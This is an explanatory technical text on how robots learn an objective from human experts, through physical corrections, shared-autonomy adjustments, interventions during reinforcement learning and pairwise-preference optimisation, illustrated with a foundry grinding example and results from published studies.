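A push usually changes more than the person intended. Someone who pulls a cup down towards the table may also tilt it, and the rule will treat the tilt as deliberate. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) propose changing only the weight of the feature that the push altered most. In the grinding example, the weight on force would still rise to 0.9, but the weight on time would stay at 1.0. This is better if the grinder wanted less force and only tolerated the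 delay.

Twelve people tested both rules by correcting a robot that carried a cup. When the cup's angle and height were both wrong, the robot learned better weights by changing one weight at a time. When only the height was wrong, changing one weight at a time prevented accidental changes to the angle, but the robot learned the height less accurately. In both tasks, the robot made fewer changes in the wrong direction with this rule, though people did not push for less time or with less force. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) considers a series of corrections together, which might help when someone uses a second push to repair a side effect of the first.

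Neither rule helps if the objective has no feature for the real reason behind a correction. Suppose the grinder reduced the force because the metal was starting to colour, but the objective does not include temperature. The weight on force rises to 0.9 under both rules. On the next casting, with a fresh belt and cool metal, the robot presses too lightly and wastes time. On a glazed belt, the metal may overheat even under light pressure, and the robot has learned nothing that would make it lift off. If the grinder then asks for more force on the cool castings, the weight falls again, and it may never settle.

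Suppose the engineer had included a normalised temperature feature, and the correction reduced it from 25 to 13. Its weight would rise by 0.05 × 12 = 0.6. Because temperature changed more than force or time, the rule that changes one weight at a time would change only the temperature weight. Engineers can test for corrections that no available feature explains, but they should also ask the grinder for her reason straight after the run, while she remembers it.

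### Adjusting force and speed during a run

In shared autonomy, the robot does the job while a person helps control it. In *Corrective Shared Autonomy for Addressing Task Variability*, Hagenow, Senft and colleagues (2021) add the person's input to the robot's planned values. If the plan is 20 newtons and the person asks for 5 more, the robot presses with 25. When the person lets go of the control, the robot returns to its plan.

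The researchers tested this with six people from a university campus on three tasks based on aircraft manufacturing. Participants stood about a metre from the work, outside the robot's reach, and used a device like a joystick. Each task included at least one deliberate error. Two rivets were 3 mm out of line, a marked spot needed harder polishing, and one pass of a roller was crooked enough to crease the vinyl sheet it was applying. In the remote-control condition, the person controlled the tool's position throughout while the robot controlled its angle.

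| Task | By hand, total | Remote control, total | Robot with corrections, total | Time spent correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting rivets | 8.5 s | 64.0 s | 44.3 s | 9.8 s |
| Polishing | 7.7 s | 24.1 s | 12.3 s | 6.3 s |
| Applying the vinyl sheet | 47.2 s | 82.7 s | 118.6 s | 14.7 s |

All three methods produced polishing and vinyl work of similar quality. People generally judged the polishing force by sound, as the grinder in the example does. With the vinyl sheet, they spent only 12% of the run making corrections, which would leave time for other work. But the robot was slower than a person in all three tasks, and corrections took little time partly because the researchers had planted few errors.

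The engineer also has to decide what the knob should change. In *Informing Real-time Corrections in Corrective Shared Autonomy Through Expert Demonstrations*, Hagenow, Senft and colleagues (2021) worked this out from the differences between demonstrations. When they cleaned paint off a curved panel with a motorised pad, they pressed harder, spun the pad faster and moved it more slowly where the paint was stubborn. Principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of quantities that vary most, showed that one combination accounted for 86% of the variation, so they used a single knob to control all three quantities.

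Nine people then used the system. With the knob, they removed 90% of the measured colour, compared with 77% when the robot worked uncorrected. In a task that also involved steering near an obstacle, they used a control that moved in three directions and removed 96%, compared with 57% without corrections. The knob turned easily within the range seen in the demonstrations and resisted beyond it, but people could push through if a spot needed more. The researchers had given the demonstrations themselves, so it is not yet known whether craft experts' variations would separate as neatly. The knob also would not adjust a habit that never varied in the demonstrations.

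Real sanding needed much more correction. In *A System for Human-Robot Teaming through End-User Programming and Shared Autonomy*, Hagenow, Senft and colleagues (2024) fitted a robot with a powered orbital sander to remove paint from a curved composite part. The robot sanded in two stages of about 21 and 10 minutes. Even with a well-tuned plan, the operator had to make corrections for most of that time to keep the robot from sanding some areas too much and others too little. The result looked good apart from a few missed patches, but the researchers evaluated it only informally.

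When the team demonstrated the system at an aircraft factory, industrial technologists said the robot was too slow and too small. They also pointed out that workers can set up existing sanding robots and then do something else. The new system spared the operator the force and vibration of sanding but took up far more of her time than those robots do. Belt grinding is probably more like sanding than like the vinyl task, so the foundry shouldn't count on one grinder supervising several robots at first.

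In all three studies, a correction affected only the run in progress. To improve the next run, the foundry would have to log each turn of the knob along with the temperature, sound and force at that moment. A turn of the knob could be better evidence than a push, because a knob that controls only force can't tilt the casting by accident.

### Taking over control

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", addresses drift in cloned policies by collecting examples from the robot's own runs. The robot tries the task, the expert supplies the right action for the situations it reached, and the engineer adds these examples to the recordings and retrains the policy. In the original version, the expert can label these situations without controlling the robot. This would work badly for a grinder, who would have to state the right force at each moment. In the human-gated version, HG-DAgger, she takes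 over when she thinks it necessary, and the robot learns from what she does.

HG-DAgger still copies the expert, so it can't do better than her corrections. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which the robot also learns by trial and error. It starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and a program that detects from camera images whether the task has succeeded. The robot then practises on the real equipment while a person watches and takes over when it gets stuck or is about to go wrong. It learns both from these interventions and from whether its own attempts succeed.

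The table compares HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger on some of the assembly tasks. Both methods had the same number of practice runs and a similar amount of intervention, and each success rate comes from 100 trials.

| Task | HIL-SERL training | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per part, HG-DAgger | Time per part, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
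| Clipping in a USB cable | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

These are excellent results for so little training, although a robot that failed 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing 100 trials in a row. The corrections mattered a great deal in some tasks. When Luo and colleagues gave the robot 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded with the memory card 48% of the time and never with the dashboard panel. But it learned to flip an object in a pan every time without any corrections.

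Grinding would need a different measure of success, because a camera may miss a thinned edge. HIL-SERL also reduces the value of success the longer it takes, which is one reason its robots became fast. Suppose success loses 10% of its value each minute. The foundry's 2-minute quick pass would be worth 0.9² = 0.81, and its 3-minute careful pass would be worth 0.9³ = 0.73. Both leave a part that meets the drawing, so the robot would learn the quick pass, even though it takes four times as much off the edge. To prevent this, the foundry would have to measure the edge after each practice run and lower the reward according to how much metal was lost.

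Research in 2026 still combines practice with correction. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts with 20 successful demonstrations, then has a person correct the robot as it practises, and compares this method with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises earlier systems for making the robot learn an entire task by reinforcement instead of separating its stages. This criticism also applies to the fitting, because ordinary programming is enough for the robot to pick up the casting and carry it to the belt. The practice and the grinder's attention can be reserved for the thin edge.

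### Correcting a general robot model

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has applied the same idea to a general vision-language-action model. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025) describes the training method, RECAP. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with an expert stepping in by remote control, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. A second model learns to predict how many more steps the robot needs to succeed. RECAP labels an action positive if it leaves the robot better placed than this model predicted, by a set margin, and negative otherwise. The robot learns from both kinds of action, and during deployment it is instructed to produce the positive kind.

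RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour in two of the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, and cut failures by about half. Amin and colleagues also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours straight and assemble boxes that a factory used for real packaging. The reward penalises every step, so it favours speed, like HIL-SERL's, and grinding would again need a term for damage to the edge.

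The method automatically labels every human correction positive, which is reasonable if experts always correct well. But Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even expert operators can't guarantee consistent corrections, because taking over disrupts the work. They find corrections useful for preventing large mistakes, and rely on the robot's own practice for finer matters such as speed. A grinder who grabs the controls in a hurry may save the casting but grind the edge too thin, so the foundry should measure the part before treating her correction as a good example.

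### Late, silent and tired experts

Even a grinder who knows what is wrong needs time to react. If the casting moves along the belt at 20 mm per second and she takes half a second to react, the robot has gone 10 mm further by the time she turns the knob. She normally eases off over the last 5 mm, so by then the edge is already damaged, and the log links her correction to the wrong place. At 5 mm per second, the same delay covers only 2.5 mm. The robot would then have to press more lightly, because slower movement removes more metal at the same force.

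Hagenow and colleagues gave people more time in their vinyl task by running the robot below full speed. Their cleaning system also let people run the robot backwards and go over a spot again, which every participant did at least once. Some participants also acted early, adding force as the pad reached heavy paint. Going back works for leftover paint or a casting seam, but it can't restore metal that has been ground away. For the thin edge, the foundry should show the grinder the robot's planned actions before it reaches that edge. The foundry should also measure her usual delay so that the engineer can shift the logged corrections back to the right place.

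When the grinder doesn't intervene, her silence is harder to interpret than a correction, because she may approve or may have been looking elsewhere. Suppose one pass in five is bad and she never interrupts a good one. A pass she lets through then has a 2% chance of being bad if she catches 90% of the bad passes, and a 13% chance if she catches 40%. With her agreement, the engineer can estimate her catch rate by planting faults in runs on scrap castings. HIL-SERL and RECAP reduce the problem by using the outcome of the attempt to evaluate the robot's uncorrected actions, so silence alone does not count as approval. For grinding, that means measuring the part as well as asking whether she was happy with it.

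A tired grinder catches fewer faults, which can make the robot appear to improve. Fewer interventions late in a shift might mean that the robot is grinding better or that the grinder has stopped watching closely. Luo and colleagues could tell the difference because they also tested the finished policies without human help. The foundry can run the same kind of test on scrap, and plant a few faults at the start and end of a session. If the grinder misses more of them at the end, the sessions are too long, and the engineer should not treat her lack of corrections late in a session as evidence that the robot was right.

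## Learning from the expert's comparisons

To correct a robot, the grinder has to know what it should have done differently and act in time. In a pairwise comparison, she only has to look at two finished fittings and say which is better, without explaining why. Preference-based optimisation uses a series of these comparisons to find good settings for the robot. Researchers have tried it on sealing, painting and food processing. In the sealing experiment, it gave a much more even result than either demonstration or tuning by hand.

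### Why choosing is easier than scoring

To score fittings out of ten, the grinder has to keep her scale steady. If she gives the first fitting an 8 and the next three are each clearly better than the last, she runs out of numbers. To compare two fittings, she only has to decide which she would rather send out, without working out how much a scratch counts against a thin edge in general. Bemporad and Piga (2019), in *Active preference learning based on radial basis functions*, cite research showing that people choose better between two options than among many. They add that picking the best option by absolute value means quantifying a clear objective, which the expert can't do.

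A comparison also gives the engineer less information than a reliable score would. It doesn't show how much better the preferred part is, why the expert preferred it, or whether either part is fit to ship. Some comparisons are hard to make. In the food-processing study described below, operators often couldn't decide which of two samples was better when the samples were poor in different ways, especially if the operators had little experience.

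### The loop

The engineer first chooses a few settings to tune, such as the force near the thin edge and the speed along it, and a safe range for each. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Make a few parts with settings spread across the ranges.
2. Show the expert two of the parts and ask which is better, or whether they are equally good.
3. Fit a surrogate cost, which is an estimate of the expert's unstated cost for every setting in the ranges.
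4. Choose the next setting to try, using the surrogate.
5. Make a part with that setting, have the expert compare it with the best one so far, and go back to step 3.

The loop ends when the expert is satisfied or the parts run out.

Step 4 has to balance promise against uncertainty. If the algorithm always tried the setting with the lowest surrogate cost, it could circle round the first decent result and never find a better one elsewhere. Bemporad and Piga therefore subtract a bonus for unexplored settings:

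score = (surrogate cost / range of surrogate costs so far) − δ × (distance bonus)

The algorithm tries the setting with the lowest score. The bonus is zero at settings it has already tried and grows with distance from them, and a larger δ gives the bonus more weight. For illustration, suppose the robot has already tried 20 newtons. A nearby setting, 22 newtons, has a scaled cost of 0.10 and a bonus of 0.02, while 35 newtons, which is far from anything tried, has a cost of 0.40 and a bonus of 0.50. With δ = 0.5, the scores are 0.09 and 0.15, so the robot tries 22 newtons. With δ = 1, they are 0.08 and −0.10, so it tries 35.

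### From answers to a surrogate cost

There are two common ways to fit the surrogate. Preferential Bayesian optimisation treats each answer as a noisy reading of the difference between two costs. If the expert perceives each cost with a random error of standard deviation σ, then:

P(A preferred to B) = F((J(B) − J(A)) / (√2 σ))

F(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With σ = 1, the probability that she prefers the careful pass (cost 2) to the quick one (cost 3) is 76%. The earlier choice model gave 73% with β = 1, so the two formulas behave similarly. The method combines these probabilities with the assumption that similar settings have similar costs to estimate each setting's cost and measure the uncertainty of that estimate. Step 4 can use this uncertainty measure in place of the distance bonus.

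The other way, GLISp, is Bemporad and Piga's method, and it does without probabilities. It builds the surrogate, Ĵ, by adding up smooth bumps and dips, one centred on each setting tried so far, and adjusts their heights until the surrogate agrees with the expert's answers:

- If she preferred A to B: Ĵ(A) ≤ Ĵ(B) − m + e
- If she found them equal: |Ĵ(A) − Ĵ(B)| ≤ m + e

The margin m is fixed in advance. Each answer has its own slack e, which is zero or more and allows the surrogate to violate that answer. The algorithm chooses the heights that minimize the total slack plus a small penalty on large heights.

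Slack is needed because people contradict themselves. Suppose the grinder prefers A to B, B to C, and then C to A. Adding the three conditions gives 0 ≤ −3m + (total slack), so a surrogate can fit all three answers only if the total slack is at least 3m. Slack lets the algorithm return the best available compromise instead of failing.

Bemporad and Piga warn that GLISp's surrogate can differ a lot in shape from the true cost, and that it may predict badly for settings far from those already tried. *GLISp-r* (Previtali, 2022) changes how the algorithm picks the next setting, to make it less likely to get stuck on one that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

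Both methods learn a cost function over settings, such as 22 newtons at 15 mm per second, whereas the objective described earlier is a cost function over features of the work, such as minutes and edge loss. A cost function over settings can be enough to tune one robot for one job, but it may be wrong once the belt or the casting changes.

### The sealing experiment

Sealing is a good test because the right speed is hard to calculate. Sealant piles up if the robot moves too slowly, and the bead is thin if it moves too fast. The best speed also depends on how tightly the path curves. In *Pairwise Preferences-Based Optimization of a Path-Based Velocity Planner in Robotic Sealing Tasks*, Roveda, Maggioni and colleagues (2021) fitted a sealing gun to a robot arm and used GLISp to tune eight parameters. Seven set the speeds for straight lines, large curves, tight curves and very tight curves. The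 eighth limited acceleration, because sudden changes of speed make the arm vibrate.

The algorithm started with five random settings, and an expert operator compared the five resulting beads in every possible pair, making ten comparisons. After that, the operator compared each new bead with the best so far. The whole process took 20 trials.

The operator also judged each bead acceptable or not on six criteria: overall quality, vibration, and evenness on each of the four kinds of path. A separate statistical model for each criterion estimated the chance that an untried setting would pass. If the chance was below 50%, the algorithm added a penalty to that setting's score. Trial 7 failed four of the six criteria, trial 10 failed all six, and trial 19 gave the best bead.

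Roveda and colleagues compared this bead with two others. To produce the first, the operator demonstrated the task five times, and an algorithm selected the most representative demonstration for the robot to reproduce. To produce the second, someone tuned the same eight parameters by hand and needed 30 trials to reach acceptable quality. They then measured the thickness at 60 points along the path, using the nozzle's diameter of 5 mm as the reference.

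| Method | Mean thickness | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 3.3 mm | 1.6 mm | 48% |
| Manual tuning, 30 trials | 3.5 mm | 1.4 mm | 40% |
| Comparisons, 20 trials | 4.7 mm | 0.3 mm | 6% |

This is a large difference, and it is more convincing because the algorithm never used the thickness measurements. The operator judged the beads by eye, and a separate measurement confirmed that the preferred bead was more even.

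The design leaves several doubts, however. Roveda and colleagues report one result for each method on one path, and 60 measurements along one bead don't show how much a second bead would differ. They did the manual tuning first so that the algorithm's results couldn't influence it, but if the same operator did both, the operator had already seen 30 beads before making the first comparison. The manual tuning also stopped at acceptable quality, while the algorithm kept searching for better results. The demonstration method came from earlier work on assembly, so a method designed for sealing might have done better. Nobody tested whether the beads formed a working seal.

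The experiment shows that an operator's comparisons can produce a very even bead in a few trials. It is weaker evidence that comparisons generally work better than good demonstrations.

### When the expert disagrees with the expert's own formula

If experts could write down an accurate cost function, nobody would need their comparisons. De Witte, Taets and colleagues (2025), in *How to Capture Human Preference*, tested this with a robot that used a finger-like tool to push a square block to a target. Four parameters set how quickly the robot corrected the block's position, its angle and the point of contact. The expert wanted the push to be accurate, fast and smooth, and wrote a formula to match:

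J = a₁ × time + a₂ × (final distance from the target)² + a₃ × aggressiveness

Aggressiveness was the square of the tool's sideways speed along the block, summed over the push. After some simulations, the expert set the weights to (0.1, 1, 1).

On the real robot, the expert compared pushes without using the formula. Each trial had 30 runs, which made 15 pairs. The algorithms found settings that satisfied the expert. In one example, a push that had timed out after about 20 seconds succeeded in about 6 seconds with the new settings.

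The expert had chosen the right three features but had badly misjudged how to trade them off. The expert's choices showed more concern for accuracy and smoothness, and less for speed, than the weights implied. De Witte and colleagues refitted the weights to (0.035, 7.5, 11) so that the pushes the expert liked best also had the lowest costs. Relative to time, the weight on missing the target rose about 21-fold and the weight on aggressiveness about 31-fold.

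Even the refitted formula often failed to match the expert's choices. It usually matched them for the best pushes, but once the final distance exceeded a certain level, the final-distance term alone matched them only about half the time. De Witte and colleagues suspected that the expert's priorities changed during a session, but found no clear pattern.

Some of this disagreement may be noise. The block's starting position varied by a few millimetres from run to run, and the expert may have been inconsistent. Showing some pairs twice would help distinguish inconsistency from a missing criterion.

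One push is better evidence of a real gap in the formula. It was slow and needed a large correction at the end, yet the formula gave it a fairly low penalty. The aggressiveness term may explain why. If the tool slides a distance D sideways at a steady speed over T seconds, this term is (D/T)² × T, or D²/T. Taking twice as long halves the term, and the refitted formula adds only 0.035 for each extra second. A large correction can therefore receive a low penalty if the robot makes it slowly. The formula had no term for needing a correction.

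### Does the learned cost do better?

De Witte and colleagues then fitted a single surrogate cost to all the expert's comparisons and used an ordinary optimiser to search for settings that minimised it. The slow push scored poorly on this learned cost, although it had not on the formula. They conclude that the learned cost captures the expert's preferences, perhaps better than the expert could state them.

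Part of their evidence is that the optimiser's pushes scored better on the learned cost than the pushes from the earlier sessions with the expert. This is weak support, because an optimiser with direct access to a score will usually do well on it, whether or not the score measures anything useful. Pushes selected by the refitted formula had also scored better on that formula than pushes selected by the expert. De Witte and colleagues explained that result by saying that the formula didn't fully capture what the expert wanted. The same explanation could apply to the learned cost.

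A cost function fitted to the expert's choices unsurprisingly agrees with them better than a three-term formula does. Comparisons not used in the fitting would be a fairer test.

The check with the expert is more informative because it doesn't depend on the learned scale. The researchers ran each of the optimiser's pushes on the real robot, and the expert's assessments agreed with the learned cost. The pushes with lower learned costs all reached the target and were less aggressive. However, De Witte and colleagues don't report how often the expert agreed, and they used the same block and nearly the same starting position throughout. The learned cost can probably find settings this expert likes on this equipment. It is less clear whether it ranks poor settings correctly, since its relationship to time, accuracy and smoothness became less distinct at higher costs.

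A plant could learn more from each mismatch between the expert's choice and the objective by asking the expert about it. If the foundry measures every fitting before the grinder compares them, the engineer can see at once when she rejects the one that scores better on the objective. Asking her what she saw may reveal a feature that the objective lacks.

The engineer can also choose pairs that test a particular weight. Suppose one fitting took 2 minutes and lost 2 tenths of a millimetre at the edge, and another took 4 minutes and lost 1 tenth. With the illustrative weights of 0.5 per minute and 1 per tenth, both have a cost of 3. If the expert keeps choosing the second, the weight on edge loss is too low relative to the weight on time, and if she keeps choosing the first, it is too high. She has to know how long each fitting took, because she can't see that by looking at it.

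### Operators who want different things

*Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, by Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), describes a trial with three operators at a Finnish research institute. They tuned the temperature, water feed and screw speed of an extruder that makes a meat substitute from pea and hemp protein. Each operator judged 15 samples that a colleague had prepared, then another 15 made with settings the algorithm proposed. All three were satisfied with the final result. They then made one to four attempts to improve on it by hand, but none preferred the new samples.

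The three operators ended up with three different settings. One favoured a high water content, and another found two distinct settings acceptable. The operators ranged from novice to expert, and the study had no independent measure of quality, so it can't show whose settings were best. A plant that ran this procedure with one operator would adopt that person's taste as its standard. A plant should check how well its experts agree before letting one of them tune the robot.

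Differences between people's preferences are welcome when the aim is comfort. In *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Painting Combining Preference-Based Optimization and Dynamic Motion Primitives*, Cella, Ristic and colleagues (2026) had a robot hold and turn a large workpiece while a person sprayed it. They used GLISp to tune how long the job took, how quickly the robot responded to the person's hand, and how far it amplified the hand's rotation. The fifteen participants each spent about an hour on the study and settled on durations of about 14 to 50 seconds. People of similar height tended to prefer similar settings.

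Everyone's side-to-side range of hand movement was 29% to 73% smaller than when they painted a stationary workpiece. The vertical range fell by 31% on average but rose for two people. Because the comparison was with a stationary robot, some of the benefit probably came from turning the workpiece at all, rather than from tuning the movement to each person.

The participants varied more in height than in skill, although Cella and colleagues call them heterogeneous. All were master's or PhD students, with an average age of 25, and they sprayed food colouring instead of paint. Their ratings of the process rose to nearly the maximum, but the published formula for the average divides by six, although the study had fifteen participants. *Preference based optimization for an adaptive human-robot painting application* (Ristic, 2025), an earlier thesis on the same system, had six participants, so the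 ratings may not cover all fifteen people. Cella and colleagues' study supports the method for fitting a robot to its user, but it doesn't show that the method can capture a professional painter's standard of finish.

### The cost in parts

The expert needs parts to compare, and some of them will be bad because the algorithm has to explore. De Witte and colleagues argue that researchers should count experiments instead of comparisons. Fifteen comparisons take 30 parts if each comparison uses two new ones, but only 16 if each new part is compared with an existing one.

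Erarslan and colleagues recommend choosing a comparison method by weighing the cost of parts against the cost of the expert's time. If parts are cheap and the expert's time is expensive, each comparison should use two new parts. If the costs are similar, the expert should compare each new part with an existing one. If parts are expensive, the expert should compare each new part with many earlier ones. Their extruder took 5 to 10 minutes to produce a sample, and judging it took about as long. The operators also had to judge samples while they were warm, so they compared each new sample only with the previous one.

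Ground castings don't spoil, so the foundry can label and keep every fitting. The grinder can then arrange the fittings in a row from best to worst. She can place a new fitting in a row of 15 with four comparisons, starting with the middle fitting and halving the remaining choices each time. The foundry then gets several answers from each expensive casting instead of one. She should use scrap castings of the right shape for the first rounds, because those rounds produce the most bad work.

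Measurements can reduce the number of parts further. In *Regularized GLISp for sensor-guided human-in-the-loop optimization*, Cercola, Lomuscio and colleagues (2025) add sensor readings to the comparisons and adjust how far the surrogate relies on them. They tested this on a simulated car suspension, with a computer program in place of the person. With two parameters to tune, the method came close to the best answer in about seven rounds, and its final error was about a tenth of ordinary GLISp's. However, the sensor readings determined the simulated preferences exactly, and real people would be less consistent than the program. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) also combines comparisons with measurements, using the Bayesian approach.

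### How many settings an expert can tune

The number of possible settings grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With five values for each parameter, three parameters give 125 combinations and eight give 390,625. Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* that tuning more than three parameters from passengers' preferences took an impractical number of experiments in their driving scenario. Roveda and colleagues, however, tuned eight parameters in 20 trials.

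The extra verdicts in the sealing experiment may explain part of the difference. A comparison without ties has two possible answers, so n comparisons can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. Eight parameters with eight values each give 8⁸, or 2²⁴, combinations, so finding the best one would take at least 24 comparisons, even if every comparison were perfectly chosen and every answer reliable. If the 20 trials include the five random starts, the sealing operator made about 25 comparisons. But six verdicts on each of 20 beads added another 120 answers, and four of the six verdicts showed which kind of curve had gone wrong. The operator also needed only a good combination, not the best one.

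Extra parameters can require much more work. Erarslan and colleagues tested their method on a 12-parameter problem with a simulated expert. On a scale from 0 to 1, the recommended setting fell short of the best by an average of 0.158 after 30 rounds and 0.022 after 100. In a real foundry, 100 rounds would require a lot of castings.

To reduce the work, Theiner and colleagues used recordings to build a model of how people drive. They used it to answer comparisons in place of the passenger, and gave these answers less weight than the passenger's own. In simulation, the algorithm then found a good driving style sooner and tried fewer bad ones. The foundry could do something similar with its recordings of the grinder. It could also take most settings directly from the recordings and use comparisons for only two or three, such as the force at the thin edge, the distance at which the robot eases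 off, and the speed along the edge.

In the block-pushing experiment, the algorithms sometimes kept proposing the value at the end of a parameter's range. This may mean that the best setting lies outside the range, but the engineer should widen the range only if the hard limits allow it.

### Ties and drifting standards

If the grinder can't tell two fittings apart but has to choose, she will guess, and the algorithm will treat the guess as a preference. Erarslan and colleagues let their operators answer "the same" and add a threshold, γ, to the preference formula. If D = J(B) − J(A), then:

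- P(A preferred) = F((D − γ) / (√2 σ))
- P(B preferred) = F((−D − γ) / (√2 σ))
- P(the same) = whatever remains

With D = 1, σ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the expert prefers A 64% of the time, prefers B 14% and calls them the same 22%. The algorithm estimates γ from the answers and can then avoid pairs the expert probably couldn't tell apart. In simulations, this gave the best results once about 10% of comparisons were ties, but an existing method did better when there were none. The three extruder operators each reported two to four ties.

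A tie can mean that both parts are excellent or that both are scrap, so the engineer should also ask whether each part is acceptable, as Roveda and colleagues did.

Comparisons still work if the grinder becomes stricter during the day, because her scores will fall but she will still put the same two fittings in the same order. They don't help if her priorities change, for example if she looks for scratches in the morning but cares mostly about the edge by the afternoon. The algorithm assumes a single fixed preference, so it will blend the two. To detect this, the engineer can repeat some of the morning's pairs in the afternoon without telling her. If her answers have changed, a boundary sample on the bench may help keep the standard steady.

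The process can drift too. If the robot always grinds the newer fitting on a more worn belt, the grinder may reject a good setting because the belt was worn. Erarslan and colleagues say their model doesn't account for random variation in production or for the order in which people see the samples. The foundry can change the belt on a fixed schedule, repeat one setting now and then as a check, and hide from the grinder which fitting is new.

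### Defects the expert can't see

An expert can compare only what she can perceive. Suppose that hotter grinding leaves a brighter surface on the fitting but damages the metal underneath, where she cannot see it. She will prefer the brighter part each time, and the algorithm will move towards hotter settings. More comparisons would only increase the algorithm's statistical confidence in the wrong settings.

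Cercola and colleagues describe a similar case in their suspension study. Some settings gave a comfortable ride but let the tyres lose their grip, and the sensors measured only comfort. Their method still found good settings because the simulated person knew exactly how long the tyres had been off the road and rejected the ones that lost grip. A real passenger might notice only the comfort. A person can make up for a missing sensor only if they can detect the problem themselves.

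Hard limits therefore have to be kept separate from the comparisons. If the foundry has set a limit of 180 °C, the algorithm shouldn't propose settings that exceed it, however good the parts look. When nobody knows in advance which settings are unsafe, the expert or a test can label each trial. *C-GLISp* (2021) adds such labels to GLISp, recording whether each trial was feasible and whether it was satisfactory, as well as which of two was better. This distinguishes dangerous settings from those the expert merely likes less. In the extruder study, by contrast, an operator who expected a blockage stopped the run and recorded the sample as not preferred.

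The foundry should also cut up and test a few of the fittings the grinder likes best, along with a few she rejected. If the preferred ones have more damage under the surface, the engineer needs to add a measurement or a tighter limit and run the comparisons again.

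## Combining the evidence into one written objective

By this stage the engineer has a table of cues and candidate limits, a set of recordings, a log of corrections and a row of ranked fittings. Each came from a different method, and they conflict in places. The robot needs a single objective, so the engineer must decide how much to trust each piece of evidence and which part of the objective it belongs in.

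### An order of work

Interviews are the cheapest way to find out what to measure, and they are the best source of reasons. Demonstrations give the robot a motion that works. Corrections show what the grinder would trade at a particular spot, such as a slower pass for a cooler edge. A comparison conveys little, but the grinder is judging a finished result, so comparisons suit the final balance between time and edge loss. This suggests an order:

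1. Assess the risks and fix the safety limits.
2. Interview and watch the experts, and list the features.
3. Record demonstrations and fit a first set of weights.
4. Run the robot on scrap castings while the grinder corrects it.
5. Use comparisons to settle the weights that are still uncertain.
6. Write the objective down, and have the grinder, an inspector and a safety engineer check it.

A mathematical argument supports putting step 3 before step 5. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) prove that demonstrations followed by comparisons give at least as much information as the reverse order. A demonstration gives the same information whenever the expert provides it, but an algorithm that already has one can choose better comparison questions. The proof assumes that the expert follows the choice model, and it doesn't cover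 interviews or corrections.

A good question has an answer that the algorithm can't predict but the expert can give easily. An older method chose questions only for their unpredictable answers, and Bıyık and colleagues show that it would rate two identical motions as an ideal pair to compare. They also give a stopping rule, which subtracts a penalty for asking each question from the information it should provide and ends the questioning when the result isn't positive for any question.

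Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, tested this order with 15 people, who taught a robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a box. Each person trained the robot once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. They judged the robot trained with comparisons better at the task and preferred training it that way, though they didn't find it easier. Each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate.

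Several robots trained only on demonstrations never reached for the goal because they had learned to weight avoiding the box too heavily, and the box stood closer to the robot in the test than in training. But the participants had to demonstrate by steering the arm from a keyboard, and many struggled. A grinder who demonstrates by holding a casting on a sensor-equipped handle should do better, so comparisons may add less to her demonstrations.

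In simulation, Palan and colleagues found that ten comparisons after one demonstration did as well as 20 to 35 comparisons with no demonstration. But on the reaching task, where good demonstrations were hard to produce, starting with three demonstrations gave worse results than starting with one.

### Reasons to change the order

If the expert has little time, the engineer can write a rough objective first and use her answers to correct it. Jeon and colleagues do this with a simulated arm that has to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. Their hand-written weights give the right motion in two layouts, but so do many other weights that give the wrong motion in two new layouts. One improved motion and one comparison are enough to rule out those other weights. The answers in this example were generated from known weights, so a real expert would probably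 need to give more of them.

Questions can also target whatever the demonstrations left unclear. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot discards what it learned about features that people demonstrated poorly, keeps the rest, and asks people to compare options that differ in the unclear features. In simulation, this did 13% better than the standard method after five questions. In a study with 12 people, the robot learned more when it chose questions this way, and also when it told people which feature to look at.

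In some of the simulations, the benefit of telling people where to look peaked after a few questions and then declined, because answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the others. The foundry could therefore ask the grinder to look only at the edge in the first few pairs, and then let her judge the whole fitting.

Comparisons also take less physical effort. Merker and colleagues' participants rated their physical effort at 3.8, while a separate group in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), who had guided the arm by hand, rated theirs at 31.7. Overall workload did not differ significantly, so switching to comparisons may not help a mentally tired expert much.

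When parts are expensive, the foundry should rely more on corrections, because one casting can yield several. When trials are dangerous, the robot can show its options in simulation. Merker and colleagues did this because running arbitrary motions on a real arm would have been unsafe. Filtering out the unsafe motions would also have removed bad examples the robot needs to learn from. A simulation can show the grinder a path that passes too close to the belt guard, but it can't show her how a surface will look, so the foundry needs scrap castings, ground behind closed guards, for that purpose.

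### Adding up different kinds of evidence

Because Jeon and colleagues treat every kind of feedback as a choice, they can combine them by multiplication:

P(all the choices, given w) = P₁(first choice, given w) × P₂(second choice, given w) × …

Each factor is the choice model with its own options and β. A demonstration the grinder struggled to give should have a lower β than a comparison she found easy.

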